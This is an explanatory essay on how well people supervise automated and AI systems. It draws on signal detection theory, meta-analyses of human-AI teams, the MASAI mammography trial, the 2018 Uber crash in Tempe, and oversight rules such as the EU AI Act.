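Suppose a machine handles 10,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A person who catches 80% of the errors misses 20. A better machine gets 10 wrong, and the person, who now rarely sees an error, catches 30% of them and misses 7. Fewer errors go uncaught with the better machine, even though the person catches a much smaller share of them.

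Even if people caught none of the better machine's 10 errors, fewer would get through than the 20 that did before. Inattention could cancel a smaller improvement, though. If the new machine made 30 errors and the catch rate still fell to 30%, 21 would get through, one more than before.

Each of the 7 errors may also be more harmful than each of the 20. An improved machine has usually stopped making the easy mistakes, so those that remain may come from unusual situations, which the person has little practice with and needs longest to understand. If each of the 7 did three times as much harm as each of the 20, the better machine would do slightly more harm overall. Organisations also tend to use a better machine more, and with three times as many cases, 21 errors would get through.

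A supervisor can also change a correct result to a wrong one, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the supervisor does this in only 0.1% of the cases the machine gets right.

| | Machine's errors | Errors the person catches | Correct results the person spoils | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 100 | 80 | about 10 | about 30 |
| Better machine | 10 | 3 | about 10 | about 17 |

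The supervisor of the first machine removes most of its errors, but the supervisor of the better machine adds more errors than they remove, even though they interfere no more often. To find out whether real supervisors do this, researchers have to compare the person and machine together with the machine alone, as well as with the person alone.

### What two judges could achieve

Signal detection theory gives a benchmark for how well a pair could do. Suppose two judges examine the same case, their errors are independent, and the evidence each receives varies equally. The pair does best by adding up the evidence and giving each judge a weight in proportion to their sensitivity, d′. The pair's sensitivity is then

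d′ of the pair = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

If the judges have sensitivities (d′) of 1.5 and 2.0, the pair should reach √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5. The sensitivities are squared because each judge's evidence differs by d′, on average, between signals and ordinary events, and the weighting multiplies that difference by d′ again. In the total, the peaks for signals and for ordinary events are therefore 1.5² + 2.0² = 6.25 apart. The standard deviation of the total is √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5, so the pair's sensitivity is 6.25/2.5 = 2.5.

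In 1985, Robert Sorkin and David Woods applied this kind of analysis to supervision by treating an automatic alarm and the person who responds to it as a single detection system. They showed that the best threshold for the alarm alone is not necessarily the best for the pair. An alarm that catches nearly everything may sound so often that a busy operator stops investigating.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how close people come to the benchmark. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. For some images they had a computer aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers told them this figure, gave them 50 practice images with the aid, and told them after every answer whether it was correct.

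The hit and false alarm rates from the first experiment give these approximate accuracies.

| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 84% |
| Person with the aid | 90% |
| Aid alone | 93% |
| Best possible combination | 96% |

The aid helped, but people would have done better by copying its answer every time. In all three experiments, their d′ with the aid was about 1.0 below the benchmark. It was also 0.24 to 0.37 below the d′ of the aid alone or the person alone, whichever was higher, though in the third experiment this smaller gap could just barely have been due to chance.

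In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. People could have followed the aid when the number was high and relied more on their own eyes when it was low. But they did just as well in the second experiment, where the aid gave no number, so they had apparently made little use of the number when they had it. Awarding points for correct answers in the third experiment did not close the gap either.

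Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how a person might combine their own judgement with the aid's. People's overall sensitivity was closest to that of someone who follows the aid on a random 93% of trials and their own judgement on the rest. But the aid's answer swayed them much less than it would sway someone using that strategy, and no model fitted both their sensitivity and their pattern of answers. The experiments therefore show how large the loss is more clearly than they show why it happens.

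The benchmark is also usually too high, because it assumes that the person and the machine make errors independently. A blurred X-ray can mislead both a radiologist and a program, and in the Spanish trial of a diagnostic assistant, doctors who had not seen the assistant's suggestion often made the same mistake. When errors overlap, even a perfect method of combining the two judgements usually gains less than the formula predicts.

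### Why better aids yield less than they could

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* reports that people used an aid less efficiently when it was more reliable, even though a more reliable aid gave them fewer bad answers to reject. Participants worked with aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved their performance, and the 60% aid did not. But participants came closest to the best result possible with their aid when it was 60% reliable, and fell far short of it with the other two.

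Reluctance to follow an aid is sensible when the aid is weak, but it hurts performance when the aid is accurate. An unbiased aid that is right 60% of the time has a d′ of about 0.5. If a person with a d′ of 2.0 combines their judgment with the aid's in the best possible way, the result is √(4 + 0.25), or 2.06, so they lose almost nothing by ignoring it. An aid that is right 96% of the time has a d′ of about 3.5, which raises the best combined d′ to about 4.0, twice what the person achieves alone.

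*Leaving money on the table* (2025) extended the result in an experiment with 127 people that also varied the difficulty of the task. Performance fell furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, which is when people had the most to gain from following the aid.

A person also adds little when the machine is much better. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), a theoretical analysis of a person assisted by an alert, concludes that a pair gains most when the two are about equally sensitive. Under the square-root formula, two equal judges together have a d′ 41% higher than either alone. If the machine's d′ is 3 and the person's is 1, their best combined d′ is √10, or 3.16, only 5% higher than the machine's alone.

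The person can easily lose that 5% by giving both judgments equal weight. Equal weighting yields a d′ of (d′₁ + d′₂)/√2, which for sensitivities of 1 and 3 is 2.83, worse than the machine alone. For sensitivities of 1.5 and 2.0 it yields 2.47, almost the 2.5 that optimal weighting gives. Equal weighting therefore works well when the two sensitivities are similar, but it does worse than the machine alone once the person's d′ is less than about 41% of the machine's.

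In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on a 2025 paper by Tobias Rieger, Linda Onnasch, Eileen Roesler and Dietrich Manzey about why highly reliable aids often lead to disappointing results. It gives three psychological reasons. The person is usually legally and ethically responsible for the decision, and so wants to contribute to it. People also underestimate how accurate such systems are, even after seeing the statistics, and they accept advice from another person more readily than the same advice from a machine.

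The evidence for the second reason is fairly good. Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew the aid was right 93% of the time and still overruled it too often. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality* (2020), people who knew an aid was even slightly unreliable trusted their own judgement over it, although their judgement was significantly worse. The wish to contribute is a plausible explanation but harder to test, because someone who overrules a machine out of pride responds the same way as someone who thinks it is wrong.

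These findings are compatible with the work on automation bias, because the same person can follow wrong advice and reject correct advice. The radiologists who rated mammograms with a simulated AI did both. Telling them to trust the AI less would probably have made them follow fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones.

### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether the combination did better than people alone, which they call human augmentation, and whether it did better than either people or AI alone, which they call synergy.

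They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The combinations performed 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the people or the AI (95% confidence interval: 0.07 to 0.39 worse). On average, adding AI helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would have done better to use whichever performed better alone.

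The result depended a lot on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both, by 0.46, when people were better, but fell 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns, with the same interface and the same AI accuracy in each case.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
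| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People did little better than guessing at spotting fake reviews, and they lost some of the AI's advantage by overruling it. They did better than the AI on the bird pictures, and seem to have recognised when its answer was better than theirs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If this is right, the supervisor of a machine that outperforms people is poorly placed to decide when to overrule it, as Bainbridge argued.

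Results also depended on the type of task. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks that required choosing among fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks that required creating something, such as a text or an image, though the gain could have been due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanations or its stated confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI advised and a person made the final decision, so the average mostly describes that arrangement.

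The average is also a poor forecast for any particular system, because the results varied enormously. The comparison with the better of the two treats all errors alike. In the earlier example, the supervisor of the better machine caught 3 errors and introduced about 10. If one of those 3 would have killed somebody and the 10 caused minor delays, the supervisor was well worth having. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three purposes of human oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy. It describes synergy as the most demanding, and a person who never achieves it may still be useful for the other two.

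In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examine all 74 papers and argue that the experiments gave people no chance to learn to work well with the AI. Participants typically attended one session, without practice, and judged a median of 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case, which they need in order to find out where the AI is weak.

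Combinations of people and AI tended to perform better in studies with feedback, averaging +0.12 compared with −0.17 without it, but neither average was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers, which averaged +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help only people who can learn which ones accompany mistakes.

Only ten studies provided feedback, and none of the studies varied it experimentally, so those ten may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bartlett and McCarley's experiments also suggest that feedback is not enough, since their participants learned the right answer every time and still did worse than the aid. However, their aid came with no explanation beyond the strength of its evidence, and Berger and colleagues found no sign that feedback helped in studies without explanations.

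Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The earlier pattern therefore also holds for generative AI. Combinations did relatively better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this comparison was exploratory.

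For this later review, AI agents found the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. The estimate of synergy uses only 171 of the 1,955 results because most experiments didn't measure how the AI performed alone. Without that measurement, an experiment can show that an AI helps people, but not whether the people add anything to the AI.

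### A trial that divided the work

The largest test of a different arrangement comes from breast cancer screening. In standard double reading, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either double reading or a system in which AI sorted the mammograms and supported the radiologists who read them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

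The AI gave each mammogram in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, the highest risk. A person therefore still looked at every image, but reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

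The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next is due. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading. The researchers concluded that AI support was non-inferior, meaning that any disadvantage was smaller than a margin they had set in advance. The rates amount to about 82 cancers with AI support and 93 with double reading. Chance alone would often produce a difference of 11, so the result doesn't support the stronger claim in AusDoc's headline.

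Screening with AI support was clearly better at finding cancers. It found 80.5% of them, compared with 73.8% in the other group, according to Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer (its specificity), so the radiologists using AI had not found more cancers simply by recalling more healthy women.

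These percentages count an interval cancer as one that screening missed. We can calculate from them that the radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, which agrees with the 29% increase that Lund University reports. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have come to light later or not at all. A woman benefits greatly if a dangerous cancer is found years early, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms exposes her to unnecessary treatment. We can't tell from the figures so far how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

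In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI did at least as well as radiologists without it, with much less work. This is consistent with the meta-analyses, which also found that AI usually helps people. No group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial did not test whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. It is still better evidence than most of the laboratory studies for anyone designing a screening programme, because the radiologists and patients were real and cancer was as rare as it is in actual screening.

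Unlike advice, sorting may have helped the radiologists by grouping likely cancers together. People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, and a pile of mammograms that all scored 10 contains far more cancers than an unsorted pile. Radiologists who know this have good reason to look harder and to report weaker signs of cancer. The trial can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the AI's other help, because every radiologist in the AI group had both.

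### Why a second checker adds less than expected

The researchers removed the second radiologist for most of the women in MASAI's AI group, and the results did not get worse. This would be surprising if a second checker helped as much as simple probability suggests. If two people each catch 80% of errors, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of errors, so together they catch 96%.

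People may check less carefully when they know that somebody else is checking too. A careful person working alone might catch 80% of errors. If two people each catch only 60%, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the pair catches 84%, and the organisation has paid for a second person to gain four percentage points. If each catches only 55%, the pair catches slightly less than 80%, which is worse than one careful person alone.

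Two checkers can catch fewer errors than expected, even if both stay careful, because some errors are hard for anyone to detect. Suppose 10% of errors are invisible to any checker. A person who catches 80% of all errors then catches eight-ninths of the visible ones. Two such people catch nearly all the visible errors, but only 89% of the total. More officers on the bridge of the *Royal Majesty* would not have helped if they had all compared the same false position with the same planned route.

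The two-person crews that Skitka and her colleagues described in 2000 did no better than students working alone. This is consistent with social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task in a group than alone. If each member had independently missed 41% of the unannounced events, as individuals with an aid did in the earlier experiment, both members would have missed the same event only 17% of the time. However, crew members sat together, so they may also have divided the displays or talked each other out of correct suspicions.

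Dietlind Cymek removed some of that ambiguity in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Her participants monitored an automated process alongside other tasks, either with sole responsibility or sharing it with another person. Those who shared responsibility checked the automation less often and detected fewer of its failures. Even the combined results of two people were no better than those of one person with sole responsibility. Cymek recorded the checks themselves, so she could measure the reduced effort directly instead of inferring it from missed failures.

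The other checker can also be a machine. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot had missed five defects. On average, people working after the robot found 3.3 of these, while people working alone found 4.2.

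People who worked with the robot searched almost the whole surface of the boards, took about as long as those who worked without it, and rated their own effort as high. An employer who tracked inspection time or coverage would have seen nothing wrong. Cymek and her colleagues suggest that people kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw, much like the drivers who watched the road and still hit the obstacle.

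Besides social loafing, the rarity of unmarked defects could also have led people working after the robot to miss more. Nearly all the defects on their boards were already marked, while people working alone had every defect to find, and people miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. A third group could separate the two explanations by working without a robot on unmarked boards that had only the five defects. If that group also found about 3.3, the cause would be rarity rather than having a partner.

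## Coordination and responsibility in joint action

People often check less when they share a monitoring job than when they work alone, yet they coordinate well in many other tasks. Two people carrying a table through a doorway match each other's pace, and either can stop the other with a word. Philosophers and psychologists call this joint action, and their accounts help explain why supervising a machine differs from working with a colleague.

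In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman set out three conditions for what he called shared cooperative activity:

- The partners respond to each other's intentions and actions.
- Each is committed to the joint activity, not only to their own part in it.
- Each is committed to helping the other if the other has trouble.

The partners' detailed plans also have to fit together. If two people want to paint a house together, but one wants it red and the other blue, they still have to agree on a colour. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* describes a later version of the account, in which the partners' common knowledge of their intentions is a separate condition. Adjusting to each other is not enough, since strangers on a crowded pavement do that without walking together.

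An autopilot falls well short of Bratman's conditions for joint action. It responds to the pilot's inputs but not to the intentions behind them, and it has no commitment to helping a confused pilot. But people can work with a machine that doesn't meet these conditions, so a designer needs to know which parts of joint action matter in practice.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, listed four requirements for people who coordinate their work:

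1. They make a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work together and to warn the others before dropping out.
2. They can predict one another's actions.
3. They can direct one another as conditions and priorities change.
4. They maintain common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share.

Maintaining common ground takes effort. At an army exercise, Klein and his co-authors watched a brigade commander telephone a staff member because he wasn't sure the man had noticed a new event on their shared display.

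A monitored machine can meet part of the compact by sounding an alert before it stops working, but only if it detects the problem. The China Airlines autopilot gave no such warning as it neared its limit. Predictability is mostly one-way, because a pilot can learn an autopilot's rules but few machines can predict what the pilot will do. Klein and colleagues warned that making a machine adapt to its user might make the machine harder to predict. Directing the machine is easier, since a pilot can enter a new heading or disconnect the autopilot. But disconnecting it leaves the pilot with the whole job, perhaps at the worst moment. Common ground is the hardest to maintain. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* believed their displayed position was a GPS fix, and the equipment had no way to check what they believed.

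### Why watching leaves misunderstandings in place

People usually repair misunderstandings by responding to each other. If a captain asks for a descent to 3,000 feet and the first officer answers "descending to 2,000", the captain hears the mistake before the aircraft reaches either altitude. The answer takes a couple of seconds and shows what the first officer understood.

A person who only watches a machine does nothing for it to respond to, so a misunderstanding about the machine can last until something tests it. Suppose a driver wrongly believes that a car will brake for stationary vehicles. On an open road, the car behaves as it would if the driver were right. The driver first sees evidence of the mistake when the car fails to slow down for a stationary vehicle.

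By then the driver has little time left. At 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres a second, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 67 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.2 seconds at full speed. If the driver takes a second to react, they must decide to brake at least 3.2 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If the car normally starts braking 4 seconds before an obstacle, the first sign of trouble is its failure to brake at that point, which leaves the driver only 0.8 seconds to decide to brake.

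### Tools and partners

Klein and colleagues conceded that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compacts that people make, but they thought some future machines might take part in the limited way that a young child or a novice can. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is more sceptical. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that comparing machines to teammates misleads designers, and that they should instead build powerful tools that people control.

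Calling a machine a partner can encourage people to expect things it doesn't do, such as speaking up when something seems odd. It may also encourage them to leave work to it, as Skitka suspected when she compared an automated aid to a colleague. But unlike a hammer, a car that steers itself for an hour requires its user to anticipate what it will do next. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues therefore made the interdependence of people and robots central to design.

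Both sides can agree on much of the engineering. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) calls for machines that people can easily redirect and whose present and future actions they can see, which are good properties in a tool as well.

The two views lead to different designs when a machine has to deal with a person's state of mind, as when an automated car must return control to its driver. A designer who wanted a partner might have the car estimate from the driver's face whether they were ready, and adjust the handover to match. A designer who wanted a tool would have the car request a takeover the same way every time, and stop if the driver did nothing. The adaptive car might suit each driver better, but its behaviour would be harder to learn. If the sceptics are right, designers should prefer fixed behaviour and direct controls, avoid names such as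 "copilot", and never let safety depend on the machine's estimate of what a person understands.

### The feeling of being in control

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an outcome through one's own actions. It matters for supervisors because an employer or a court may hold them responsible for results they don't feel they produced.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested how people's sense of control changes with automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft whose heading had to change when another aircraft was in the way. The computer detected the conflict in all four conditions. In the least automated condition, the person chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. The computer chose the heading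 in the second condition, chose and set it in the third, and did all three steps in the fourth.

After a delay, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated how long the delay had been, which measured their sense of agency indirectly, because people tend to judge the interval between a movement and its effect as shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary. Psychologists call this intentional binding. Participants also rated directly, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

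With each step up in automation, the estimates grew longer and the ratings fell. Within each person, the correlation between the two measures across the four conditions was strong, averaging −0.84. But any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly, even if they change for different reasons. For example, a person who has just chosen and set a heading has been busier, and that alone could affect their sense of time.

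Another problem is that participants in the fully automatic condition pressed nothing, so they judged the delay from a light and a sound instead of from their own action. This difference can't explain the whole result, because the estimates also differed among the three conditions with a button press. However, automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds.

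Researchers also dispute what binding measures. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments that found similar binding when nobody intended the action, and *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites research that attributes the effect to causation. On this view, a short estimate shows that a person sees one event as the cause of another, not that they feel responsible for either. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no significant association between binding and scores on a questionnaire about agency. This is only modest evidence against the measure, since a person's general sense of agency may differ from what they feel during one task.

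Direct ratings avoid this dispute, but they can also mislead. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had 60 adults follow a moving target with a joystick while a computer secretly reduced their errors by a set percentage. Participants felt more in control as the help increased, and less so only once the computer removed more than 90% of the error. Under full automation, they felt less in control than with no help.

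Berberian's participants lost one part of the task after another, whereas Ueda's had to keep moving the joystick to stop the cursor from disappearing. Continuous movement and good results may be enough to make people feel in control even when they contribute little. A designer could therefore raise operators' sense of agency without giving them more power to prevent a failure. Berberian and his co-authors left open whether a stronger feeling of control goes with better performance.

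### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental system to do all the driving on fixed routes. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

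| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
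| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, so it began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The system detected her in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification changed, it disregarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

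Uber included the pause deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. If the car had started braking when the pause began, and had instantly reached the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at under 20 mph instead of 39.

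Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she had spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, including one look of 26.5 seconds. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

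She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and so would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The average takeover time in simulator studies is 2.72 seconds, which is within that range, so some attentive supervisors might have braked too late to miss her. They would still have had a far better chance than someone looking down.

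Uber had removed several protections that didn't depend on Vasquez's attention, or that would have supported it:

- It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.
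- About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator also had to record unusual events on the tablet.
- It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.
- It had no safety division, and its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, doubled as safety manager.

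The company had reason to expect distraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. Vasquez had already completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and uneventful experience like this leads people to check less.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. These findings explain the crash but do not assign legal blame.

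The criminal case dealt only with the operator. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor had worked with Uber, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday quotes the prosecutor as saying she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time with no second employee in the car.

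### Who answers for a missed failure

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can protect an automated system much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a collision. The person nearest the failure takes the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control over it, which shields the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France 447, where public criticism of the pilots drew attention away from the automation they had to work with.

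The Tempe case fits this description in part. Uber's engineers and managers made the decisions that left Vasquez as the last safeguard, and only she faced a criminal charge. But she could have watched the road, as Uber had trained her to do. She streamed a show throughout the drive, which is different from losing concentration after an honest effort to watch.

An operator's responsibility can fairly be judged by what a conscientious person could have done in the same position. Someone who had been watching for the five seconds before the alert probably could have saved Herzberg, though nobody could reliably have done so once it sounded, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator did have a duty to watch, but that doesn't reduce the company's responsibility. Two parties can each be fully at fault for failing to prevent the same death, and the company could also have guarded against predictable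 lapses.

Ben Green extends the argument from accidents to regulation in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to show that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the agency's case.

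A defender of oversight rules can reply that people do catch some errors, and that those affected by a system can appeal to a named person with the authority to stop it. Dropping the requirement could remove both protections. This is a good reason to keep human oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight works. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with keeping it, and it would be reasonable to measure how many errors reviewers catch before relying on them.

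Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. The article sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. Awareness alone may do little, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about automation bias reduced only some of their errors. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately, though each may still rely on the other to be careful.

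These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Civil courts can divide responsibility, which the Tempe prosecution did not do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, partly because he was pressing the accelerator. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to him and 33% to Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

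Other juries have sided with Tesla. In October 2023, a California jury found that a fatal 2019 crash was not caused by a manufacturing defect in Autopilot. Two verdicts on different facts do not establish a general rule. But the Miami jury, which heard that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, held the company partly responsible even though the driver was not watching.

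## Measures that improve monitoring or reduce the need for it

Each remedy for poor monitoring fixes only part of the problem. A camera can keep a driver's eyes on the road, but it can't correct the driver's belief that the car is about to brake. An organisation therefore needs to know which step of monitoring fails before it chooses a remedy, and it may find that changing the job works better than trying to improve the person doing it.

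### Staying alert and looking

A short rest can restore some of what people lose during a watch. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested this with 521 students. A small oval flashed on a screen every 1.2 seconds, and the students had to press a key when it appeared 25 millimetres from the centre instead of 20. After about three and a half minutes, some rested for 1.76 minutes while a countdown showed when the task would resume. Others carried on or did a different task for the same length of time. The table gives sensitivity as A′, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

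| What people did for 1.76 minutes | A′ just before | A′ just after |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.860 | 0.913 |
| Remembered letters | 0.859 | 0.882 |
| Watched for a rare letter | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| Remembered positions | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Carried on | 0.874 | 0.831 |

Only the gain from resting and the loss from carrying on were statistically significant. In a shorter version with 266 students, people who switched to watching for a letter declined about as much as people who carried on. Moving an operator from one screen to another may therefore help much less than letting them rest.

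The task took less than ten minutes, and 18% of the ovals were targets, so the result may not carry over to a night shift in a control room. A′ can also change when people merely become more or less cautious. Breaks have a drawback too, because somebody else has to take over the watch and starts without a feel for what the process has been doing.

People are reluctant to report a signal when signals are rare, and breaks don't make signals more common. Airports address this with software that adds a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners then see threats more often and get feedback on what they missed.

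The ideal observer from signal detection theory shows how much inserting test signals could help. If its sensitivity (d′) is 2.5 and misses are as bad as false alarms, it reports 28% of signals when 1% of cases contain one. Adding about 42 test signals to every 1,000 real cases raises the prevalence to 5%. If the tests look exactly like real signals, the observer then reports 53% of real and test signals alike. Because the higher prevalence lowers its criterion for reporting a signal without changing its sensitivity, false alarms also rise, from about 1 to about 8 per 1,000 ordinary cases.

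In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and full feedback reduced misses during longer stretches with rare targets and no feedback. The method suits work that comes as separate cases, such as bags or scans. It is harder to use on a live process, where a simulated fault could hide a real one or prompt an operator to shut down a healthy plant.

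Carmakers monitor whether the driver is paying attention. Cabrall and colleagues compared the Level 2 systems of seven manufacturers in about 2017. Most used the steering wheel to gauge attention, and only Cadillac's used a driver-facing camera. Tesla's had the longest series of warnings. Judging by owners' videos, beeping began about 15 seconds after the first visual warning. After about 30 seconds, the car announced that automatic steering would be unavailable for the rest of the drive and began to slow down.

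At 110 km/h, a car travels more than 900 metres in 30 seconds. Warnings this slow can't help a driver avoid an obstacle ahead, so any benefit has to come from teaching drivers to look away less. Cameras can trigger warnings sooner, but many systems have used them poorly or not at all. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 partial-automation systems and gave 11 its lowest grade.

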